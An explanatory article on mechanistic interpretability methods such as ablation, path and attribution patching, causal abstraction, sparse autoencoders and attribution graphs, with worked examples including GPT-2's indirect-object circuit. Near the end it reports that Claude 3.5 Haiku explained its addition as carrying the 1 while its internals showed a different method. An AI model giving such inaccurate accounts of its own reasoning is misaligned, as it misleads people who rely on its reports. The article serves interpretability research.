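Suppose a component's activation a is 11 on the current input, 10 on average and 9 on another input. The next unit computes relu(a − 8).

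| Ablation | Replacement for a | Next unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 2 |
| Resampled | 9 | 1 |

Setting a component to zero switches it off, but in this example it also removes a constant 10 that the next unit depends on. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps for this reason. Replacing the component's value with its average over a set of reference inputs keeps what is constant across those inputs and removes what varies. The average can still be a value the component never takes, such as ½ for a component that is always 0 or 1. Resampling uses the component's actual value on another input, but this brings in information about that input.

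*reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying models that score text by human preference, recommends zero ablation when there is no suitable second input, but warns that it produces activations outside the model's normal range.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching has an older relative in causal inference, *mediation analysis*, which separates the effect that passes through a chosen variable from the effect that bypasses it. Write m(x) for a component's normal activation on input x, and Y(x, m) for the output when the input is x and the component is held at m. Changing the input from x to x′ then has three effects:

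- total effect = Y(x′, m(x′)) − Y(x, m(x))
- direct effect = Y(x′, m(x)) − Y(x, m(x))
- indirect effect = Y(x, m(x′)) − Y(x, m(x))

A perturbation method measures the total effect of changing the input from x to x′. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the input but holds the component at the value it had under x. To measure the indirect effect, she keeps the input at x and gives the component the value it would have had under x′. This second procedure is activation patching, with x as the corrupted input and x′ as the clean one.

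In a linear network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a nonlinear network they may not. If an output is Y = x × m, where x is the input and m is a component with m(x) = x, changing x from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1. The direct and indirect effects are both 0, because changing only the input or only the component leaves the other at 0, so the product stays at 0.

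*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses a different indirect effect, Y(x′, m(x′)) − Y(x′, m(x)), which always sums with the direct effect to the total effect. In the example, this indirect effect equals 1. This definition amounts to corrupting the component in the clean run instead of restoring it in the corrupted run, so choosing between the two definitions raises the AND and OR problem again.

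*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied these ideas to gender bias in GPT-2 models of several sizes. Patching all the attention heads together gave an indirect effect larger than the direct one in every model except the smallest. In those models, most of the bias therefore passed through attention, though other components, such as word representations, accounted for some of it.

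### One route at a time

An indirect effect still combines all the paths from a component to the model's output. A transformer has many such paths, because each component adds its output to the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input.

*Path patching* isolates one of them. The researcher chooses a sender and a receiver and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the original input and an altered input, and save the activations from both.
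2. Recalculate the receiver's activation as if the sender had its altered value, while holding the other routes at their original values.
3. Run the original input again with the receiver set to this new activation, and let everything after it respond.

The feature in the earlier example has an occlusion score of zero because it adds 3 to the output through one neuron and subtracts 3 through another. Path patching finds both contributions by removing the feature from one route at a time, which lowers the output by 3 for the first route and raises it by 3 for the second.

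Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can separate two arrangements that look alike in ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching only the direct route from A to the output reveals the difference, because only the second arrangement has that route.

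*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses path patching to study how GPT-2 small favours years later than a given one. It replaces the given year with one ending in 01, so a component that normally promotes later years promotes almost any year, including wrong ones. Changing only what one MLP sends directly to the output shows whether that MLP has a direct effect, and not just an effect through later layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to any set of paths, which can express hypotheses that a list of components cannot.

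### Estimating thousands of patches

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and path patching needs one for each route. This is manageable for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, but takes a lot of compute for a large model with many prompts.

*Attribution patching* estimates the effects instead. For a component with activation a in one run and a′ in the other,

estimated effect = (gradient of the output measure at a) · (a′ − a).

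The gradient is the slope of the output measure with respect to the activation. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this slope for every component at once. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Barez and colleagues give a version for connections between components that takes the same amount of computation.

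The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation, but if the relationship is curved, the slope at the starting point predicts the output at the end point poorly. For example, if the output measure is a² and the patch changes a from 1 to 3, the slope at 1 is 2 and the change in a is 2. The estimated effect is therefore 2 × 2 = 4, while the real effect is 9 − 1 = 8.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where this error comes from. Earlier fixes focused on local curvature, meaning the curvature of the patched component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. But the output's curvature depends on how the rest of the network responds. In the models tested, it was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature made them worse.

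Their correction adds a second-order term:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ, with δ = a′ − a.

The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the example, H is 2 and δ is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4 and the corrected effect is 8, which is the true value. The calculation needs only the product of H and δ, which a second backward pass computes. For large changes, the researchers divide δ into several steps and correct each one.

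The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of real effects, for the five components with the largest real effects. "Names" is the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, and "facts" is the task of recalling facts such as a landmark's city.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
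| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The five-step correction works very well on names in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the activation changes were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. But for facts, errors of 40% or more remain even after five steps. The paper reports that one step cuts the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but only one of the 14 combinations of model and task in its main comparison shows a reduction of at least 72%.

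Such errors can change which components a researcher studies. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. A warning score can be calculated by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate. For this head it was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. A sensible approach is to estimate every component's effect with attribution patching, correct the flagged estimates, and then run real patches on the components that matter to the conclusion.

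### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The names task comes from a study by Wang and colleagues that became the standard example of tracing a behaviour through a language model. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A typical prompt, which He and colleagues also used, is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the indirect object is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

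Replacing words shows what the answer depends on. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right completion, so a model that does the task must rely on that word. To find out how GPT-2 small uses it, Wang and colleagues looked for a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. Their altered inputs used the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition. An average over ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

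The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using path patching from each head directly to the output, they found three heads that favoured the right name, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). At the end of the prompt, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check whether the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the representations of various names through the heads' weights. The name they had passed in was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

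Patching had shown only that the heads were relevant. The second test, which measured copying, adds evidence about their role and supports the researchers' label for them, "name movers".

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention depends on how well a *query* computed at the current position matches *keys* computed at earlier ones. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, and changing these heads shifted the name movers' attention towards "John". Repeating the process brought the total to 26 heads in seven classes.

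| Class | Position | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" one place forward |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | second "John" | send a similar signal, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | end of prompt | steer the name movers away from "John" |
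| Name movers | end of prompt | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | end of prompt | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | end of prompt | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The signal from the second "John" could carry either the name itself ("avoid John") or a position ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). In the task's prompts, both always refer to the same word, so changing words and reading the answers cannot show which one the signal carries. Patching can show this by creating a run in which the name and the position refer to different words.

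Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences in which the repeated name first appeared in a different position. This reduced the score difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on where the name first appeared. The S-inhibition heads also carry a signal about the name itself, but it has less influence than the position.

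The negative name mover heads would be equally hard to find from the model's inputs and outputs alone. They lower the right answer's score, and the final score shows only the net effect of these heads and the ones that raise it.

The circuit also suggested a new test of behaviour. If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should cause more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the prediction followed naturally from it.

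The analysis needed path patching and a good deal of manual inspection to find some of the heads. When Zhang and Nanda instead patched one head at a time, swapping the second name for the other one and looking for unusually large effects, they found only one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate token heads they were looking for.

Researchers still use the task as a reference because they can compare new results with the known circuit, which is one reason *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives for choosing it. The paper measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 79.7%. The earlier figure of 99.3% is probably higher because it is based only on comparing the two names.

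### Two bowling videos

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) applies patching to a 12-layer video transformer trained to name human actions, using two clips for which the output hardly differs. In one clip a bowling ball hits the pins, and in the other it rolls into the gutter. The model labelled both "bowling", so the label alone gives no evidence that the model distinguished the two outcomes.

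Inside, the activations for the two clips moved further apart with depth. The size of the difference grew from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 in the last layer. Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run and measured the resulting change in the last layer:

recovery = (size of the change caused by the patch) / (size of the strike–gutter difference),

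with a minus sign if the change pointed away from the strike activations.

| Layer | Attention block | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 60% |
| 6 | 44% | 49% |
| 8 | 38% | 42% |
| 9 | 44% | 59% |
| 10 | 48% | 43% |

MLP blocks recovered more than attention blocks in layers 4 to 9, but less in layer 10. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence about the outcome and MLPs compose it into a concept of success or failure.

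That division of labour is plausible, since attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, but the percentages don't establish it. They compare how much the blocks change the last layer, which doesn't show whether a block is gathering or composing. The recovery measure also counts the size of a change almost regardless of its direction. A change half as large as the strike–gutter difference, at an angle of 89 degrees to it, would count as 50% recovery while moving the activations less than 1% of the way. The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, since the MLP figures for layers 4 to 10 add up to more than 350%.

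Chereddy also zeroed the 10% of video tokens that contributed most to "bowling" in each clip. In the strike clip, the score for "bowling" fell only from 17.00 to 16.66. Chereddy treats this as evidence that the network represents the outcome separately from the label. But the experiment measured the label's score, not the outcome signal, so it mainly shows that the label doesn't depend much on those tokens.

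The study still usefully shows that the network's activations distinguish two videos that get the same label, and that many blocks carry part of the difference. It is less certain whether that difference represents the outcome. With only one pair of clips, it could also reflect the background or the camera angle, a limitation that Chereddy acknowledges.

### How much of the behaviour does a circuit account for?

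For a whole circuit, necessity and sufficiency become matters of degree. Let M be the average performance of the intact model on some measure. Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / M

sufficiency = (performance with everything outside the circuit ablated) / M.

Both scores depend on the replacement values. The survey recommends comparing each score with those of random sets of components of the same size, because removing enough of any network will damage it.

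When Wang and colleagues set the heads outside their circuit to average values, the score difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. This measure of sufficiency covers only attention, because the researchers left all the MLPs intact, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer. The measure also compares averages, so a circuit that scored too high on some sentences and too low on others could still look accurate.

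The three name movers had a necessity score of only about 5%, because other heads took over when the researchers removed them. A component with a low necessity score may therefore still contribute to the effect in the intact model.

High sufficiency can also be misleading. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came closer to the full model's score than the larger circuit did (within 0.1), partly because it left out heads that lower the score. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether both scores changed by the same amount. The larger circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score.

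Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. They cite no measurements for the range, so it is best read as a rule of thumb from experienced researchers. It also can't be compared directly with the 87% above, which is a ratio of averages. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual inputs or provide backup, and these could matter a great deal in a safety test even if they contribute little on average.

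## How is a proposed algorithm tested against a network's internals?

Patching shows which components carry an effect, but a label such as "name mover" is also a claim about what a component does. A researcher can test that claim if it predicts the exact output a swap should produce, not just that the output will change. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale in GPT-2 by separating the repeated name from its position and patching each in turn.

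*Causal abstraction* makes this a general test. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, picks a place in the network for each of the causal model's variables, and makes the same swaps in both. If the swaps always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that pairing of variables and places.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a particular component, and then adds c. To test this, the researcher performs an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching where the hypothesis predicts the resulting output. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *base*, but replaces the component's activation with the one it has on another input, the *source*.

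1. Run the algorithm on the base (1,2,3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on the source (4,5,6). S is 9.
3. Run it on the base again with S set to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the component's activation from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network also outputs 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the component has no effect here, and 15 would suggest that it already holds the total. An output of 12 fits the hypothesis, but a component holding a + c or b + c would also give 12, because every number in this source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base. An explainer from Stanford AI Lab uses the same source with (1,3,5) as the base, which works better because only a + b gives 14.

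| The component holds | Output, base (1,2,3) | Output, base (1,3,5) | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 | 6.7% |
| a | 9 | 12 | 10% |
| b | 9 | 11 | 10% |
| c | 9 | 10 | 5.5% |
| a + b | 12 | 14 | 100% |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 6.7% |
| b + c | 12 | 12 | 6.7% |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 | 10% |

The table assumes that the rest of the network supplies whatever the component lacks and adds it on. The last column gives the *interchange intervention accuracy* of the hypothesis that the component holds a + b:

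accuracy = (pairs for which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (pairs tested).

Here the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the test pairs every base input with every source input. All eight networks add perfectly without intervention, so ordinary accuracy would be 100% in every row. If the component really holds b + c, the network matches the algorithm only when a − c is the same in both inputs, as it is for (1,2,3) and (4,5,6).

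Even a component with no effect scores 6.7% by chance. This chance score is much higher when there are few possible outputs, and with two equally common labels it could easily be 50%. An interchange accuracy of 70% is therefore hard to judge without knowing what an irrelevant component would score.

A score of 100% also doesn't show that the component stores S itself. The swap copies the activation in whatever form the network stores it, so a component holding 2S passes if later layers halve it. A pair of neurons that held a and b separately, before any addition, would pass too, since copying both brings in 4 and 5 for the network to add later. Copying only one of the two neurons would reveal this, because with the base (1,2,3) the output would be 9.

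Stanford AI Lab describes two perturbation methods, LIME and permutation importance, as causal abstraction with only two variables, an input and an output. Such a model omits what happens between them, so no swap inside the network could disprove it.

Researchers who can train the network themselves can also use *interchange intervention training*. They perform swaps during training and correct the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's, which pushes it to keep S in the chosen component. This method doesn't help with a finished model, where researchers have to find S.

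### Finding where a variable is stored

The search can be very long because a variable might be in any part of any layer or any group of parts. Stanford AI Lab suggests narrowing it with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, and with attribution scores for the components themselves. But a variable may not match any set of neurons.

For example, suppose two neurons hold mixtures of S and c:

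n₁ = 2S − c and n₂ = S + 2c.

The network's output is (n₁ + 3n₂)/5, which equals S + c. On the base (1,2,3) the neurons hold 3 and 9, and on the source (4,5,6) they hold 12 and 21. Copying n₁ alone gives an output of 7.8, copying n₂ alone gives 13.2, and copying both gives 15. None of these is 12, the sum of the source's S (9) and the base's c (3). The network still represents S along a *direction*, a fixed combination of the two neurons, since (2n₁ + n₂)/5 always equals S. Moving the base activations along this direction until S is 9, with c still at 3, sets both neurons to 15. The output is then (15 + 45)/5 = 12.

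*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such directions from data:

1. Choose a layer and the number of directions, k, that the variable may occupy. Keep the network's weights fixed.
2. Start from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activation space, which gives a new set of axes.
3. For each pair of inputs, write both activations in the new axes, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the later layers respond.
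4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the output moves closer to the algorithm's prediction.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on pairs that the search has not seen.

For a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

h(new) = h(base) + [u · (h(source) − h(base))] u.

In the example, u is (2,1)/√5 and the activations differ by (9,12). The formula adds (12,6) to (3,9), which gives (15,15) as before.

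The last step matters because the search maximises the same agreement that the researcher will report as evidence. With enough directions and few enough pairs, the search could fit the examples without finding anything general. The method also requires someone to propose S first.

### Swaps that should change nothing

*Causal scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests the opposite kind of prediction, that a swap will leave the output unchanged. If a component holds only a + b, researchers should be able to swap its activations between any two inputs with the same a + b without changing the output.

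For the base (1,2,3), the activation of the S component can come from a run on (0,3,8), because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. The activation of the component that supposedly holds c can come from (7,7,3). Components that the hypothesis leaves out can take values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6 after these replacements. If the S component instead held b + c, the swap would bring in 3 + 8 = 11, and adding a = 1 would give an output of 12.

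For a language model, researchers usually compare average performance before and after scrubbing, since few hypotheses preserve every output exactly. A large drop shows that the hypothesis leaves out something the behaviour depends on. Scrubbing is therefore a good check for omissions, which an interchange intervention on one variable can miss because it doesn't intervene on the rest of the network.

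A hypothesis can pass this test by including too much. For example, the hypothesis that every component depends on the complete input allows no swaps between different inputs. The network's activations therefore stay the same and the hypothesis passes, even though it explains nothing. A researcher needs to check how many different activations the hypothesis allowed her to exchange, as well as how much of the network's performance remained.

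### Neurons, directions and sparse features

These tests work on any unit that a researcher can isolate, so a researcher who starts without a hypothesis must still choose which units to test. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in the mid-2010s found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation. Many other neurons appeared to be *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated things.

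The usual explanation has been *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more internal features than it has dimensions. For instance, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with a value of 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A relu sets the negative readings to zero, which gives the correct values. But when two features are active at once, each with a value of 1, each reads as ½. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, so that few are active together.

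To undo superposition, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = relu(W h + b), and ĥ = D f + d.

Each entry of f is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the corresponding column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of f, so most entries of f are zero on any given input. A *transcoder* is similar but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace that part of the computation.

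The dictionary provides candidate features that nobody had to think of in advance. But Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a feature, even one with a convincing description. They also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. So a high score on those evaluations is poor evidence that training found the network's own units.

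The dictionary's contents also depend on its size. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activations and found that a larger dictionary contained features missing from a smaller one, which may only mean that the smaller one had run out of room. Their other finding, that features in a large dictionary can break down into more general ones, is harder to explain this way. For example, a feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany", so the larger dictionary's entries were not basic units either.

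### The case for returning to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and built a method that traces circuits directly through the neurons.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire rejected superposition as the explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many seemingly unrelated responses grew out of one another. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and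 eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second choice affects the figure a lot, because someone who had not watched the "iy" neuron develop might reasonably count two functions.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP blocks on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom related to a neuron's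 subject. More convincingly, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, at least where the neuron fired strongly.

The sparsity figure comes from a favourable case. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The share falls with size, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, and a person trying to follow the computation has to deal with all of them.

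Researchers had mostly studied which inputs make a neuron fire. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to both a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the Gospels, the fourth of which has John as its author. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these two prompts. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

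Neurons have an advantage for testing mechanisms because they are part of the network, so a researcher who swaps a neuron's activation doesn't have to worry that a dictionary has described it badly. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the variable that an algorithm needs may be spread across all of them, even if each one is readable. An interchange intervention would then have to swap the activations of the whole group.

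In practical uses, how well individual neurons compare with trained methods depends on the task. For safety applications, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Tracing a language model's steps

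Sparse features have so far produced some of the most detailed accounts of a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They used *attribution graphs*, which show how internal features influence one another on one prompt:

1. Train a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs.
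2. Run a prompt. Keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output.
4. Remove weak links, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Go back to the original model, change the features in a group, and compare the effect with the graph's prediction.

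A prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas illustrates the last step. The model answers "Austin", and the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento". This is very close to an interchange intervention. The two-step algorithm "find the state, then its capital" predicts that answer, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

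### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two routes that run side by side.

| Step | Rough route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | "add something near 57" | "add something ending in 9" |
| Combine the two | "about 36 plus about 60" | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | "near 92" | "ends in 5" |

The model combines the two descriptions and answers 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. In principle, this method never has to carry a 1. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the one nearest the rough estimate is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

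To label the features, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. This matters for the middle row because, on 36 + 59 alone, a feature for "6 plus 9" looks the same as a feature for "the sum ends in 5". They differ across all the sums, since 7 + 8 should activate only the second.

The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next thing to predict was the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which fits the label because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature also changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on later features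 for the sum.

The swap is good evidence about the last-digit feature's role, especially because it worked in a different setting from the one the label came from. It is weaker evidence about the rough route, and it is only one swap. A full test would repeat the swap over many sums and report an interchange accuracy. That would first require a more exact algorithm, because "near 92" is too vague to predict the model's output after a swap. If the rough estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 8 is 88, but if it is 94, the nearest is 98.

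More generally, the transcoder behind these graphs may reproduce the model's activations through different steps than the model uses, and because attention is held fixed, the graphs cannot show why the model attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They put the most trust in how interventions change the model's actual output, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model at earlier layers.

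The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same two routes as before and did not support that account. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by training on the answers. The model described a correct way to add, so without the graph a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

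### What changing the digits would have shown

An analyst without access to the internals could replace each digit with 0 and record how much the answer falls. If the model adds correctly, the results are as follows.

| Digit replaced | New sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 36 | 06 + 59 = 65 | 30 |
| 6 in 36 | 30 + 59 = 89 | 6 |
| 5 in 59 | 36 + 09 = 45 | 50 |
| 9 in 59 | 36 + 50 = 86 | 9 |

These scores have none of the usual faults. The replacements are ordinary digits, the four scores add up to 95, and the Shapley values match the scores because the digits do not interact. The scores correctly show that the answer depends on every digit, and how much it depends on each.

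The scores would be identical for a model that carries the 1, one that combines a rough estimate with a last digit, and one that has memorised all 10,000 sums. They also resemble column addition, because the tens digits count ten times as much as the ones digits. An analyst who had read the model's own explanation could easily mistake the scores for confirmation of it.

Even a wrong answer may not show which method a model used. Different methods can fail in different ways, but a model that failed to carry the 1 would give the same answer, 85, as one whose rough estimate came out at 88.

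## Do interventions inside the network settle its mechanism?

Interventions on components can distinguish networks that no change to the input could, as deleting one unit did for the two networks that compute |x₁ − x₂|. But more than one mechanism may remain possible no matter how many interventions we make. A computer chip is a useful test case because engineers already know how it works.

### Removing every transistor

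*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The loss made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped one or two games for the remaining 385.

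No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore consider it grossly misleading to call some of these 385 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", as a researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might. Suppose one transistor passes a carry from one binary digit to the next, and only Donkey Kong happens to need that carry while it starts. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, even though its function has nothing to do with the game.

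Recording the transistors' activity was misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it.

A list of which transistor losses stop which games leaves out how the chip works. In an engineer's account, the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that adds or subtracts them. That unit consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

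The result counts against removal more than against intervention in general. Starting a game involves much of the chip, and Jonas and Kording think removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had guessed it. A researcher could use an interchange intervention, copying a register's contents from one run into another and checking whether the sum changes as predicted. It is harder to rule out other guesses that would pass the same test.

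### How many explanations fit one small network?

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues looked for every explanation that would pass, using networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for a computer to enumerate all the candidates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 study as the most systematic demonstration of the problem.

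Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They examined two strategies a researcher can use, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique result. The networks contained several circuits that made no errors, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the tests of causal abstraction, and a single algorithm could fit in more than one place in the network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

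A network built by hand makes it easier to see where the extra explanations come from. It has four units:

u₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = relu(x₁ + x₂), u₄ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Its score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 2u₄, and it outputs 1 if the score is above ½. The table gives each unit's contribution.

| Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | −2u₄ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
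| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

We can set some units to zero and check whether the rest still produce correct answers. Of the 16 possible sets of remaining units, six do. The two smallest are {u₁, u₂} and {u₃, u₄}, which have no unit in common.

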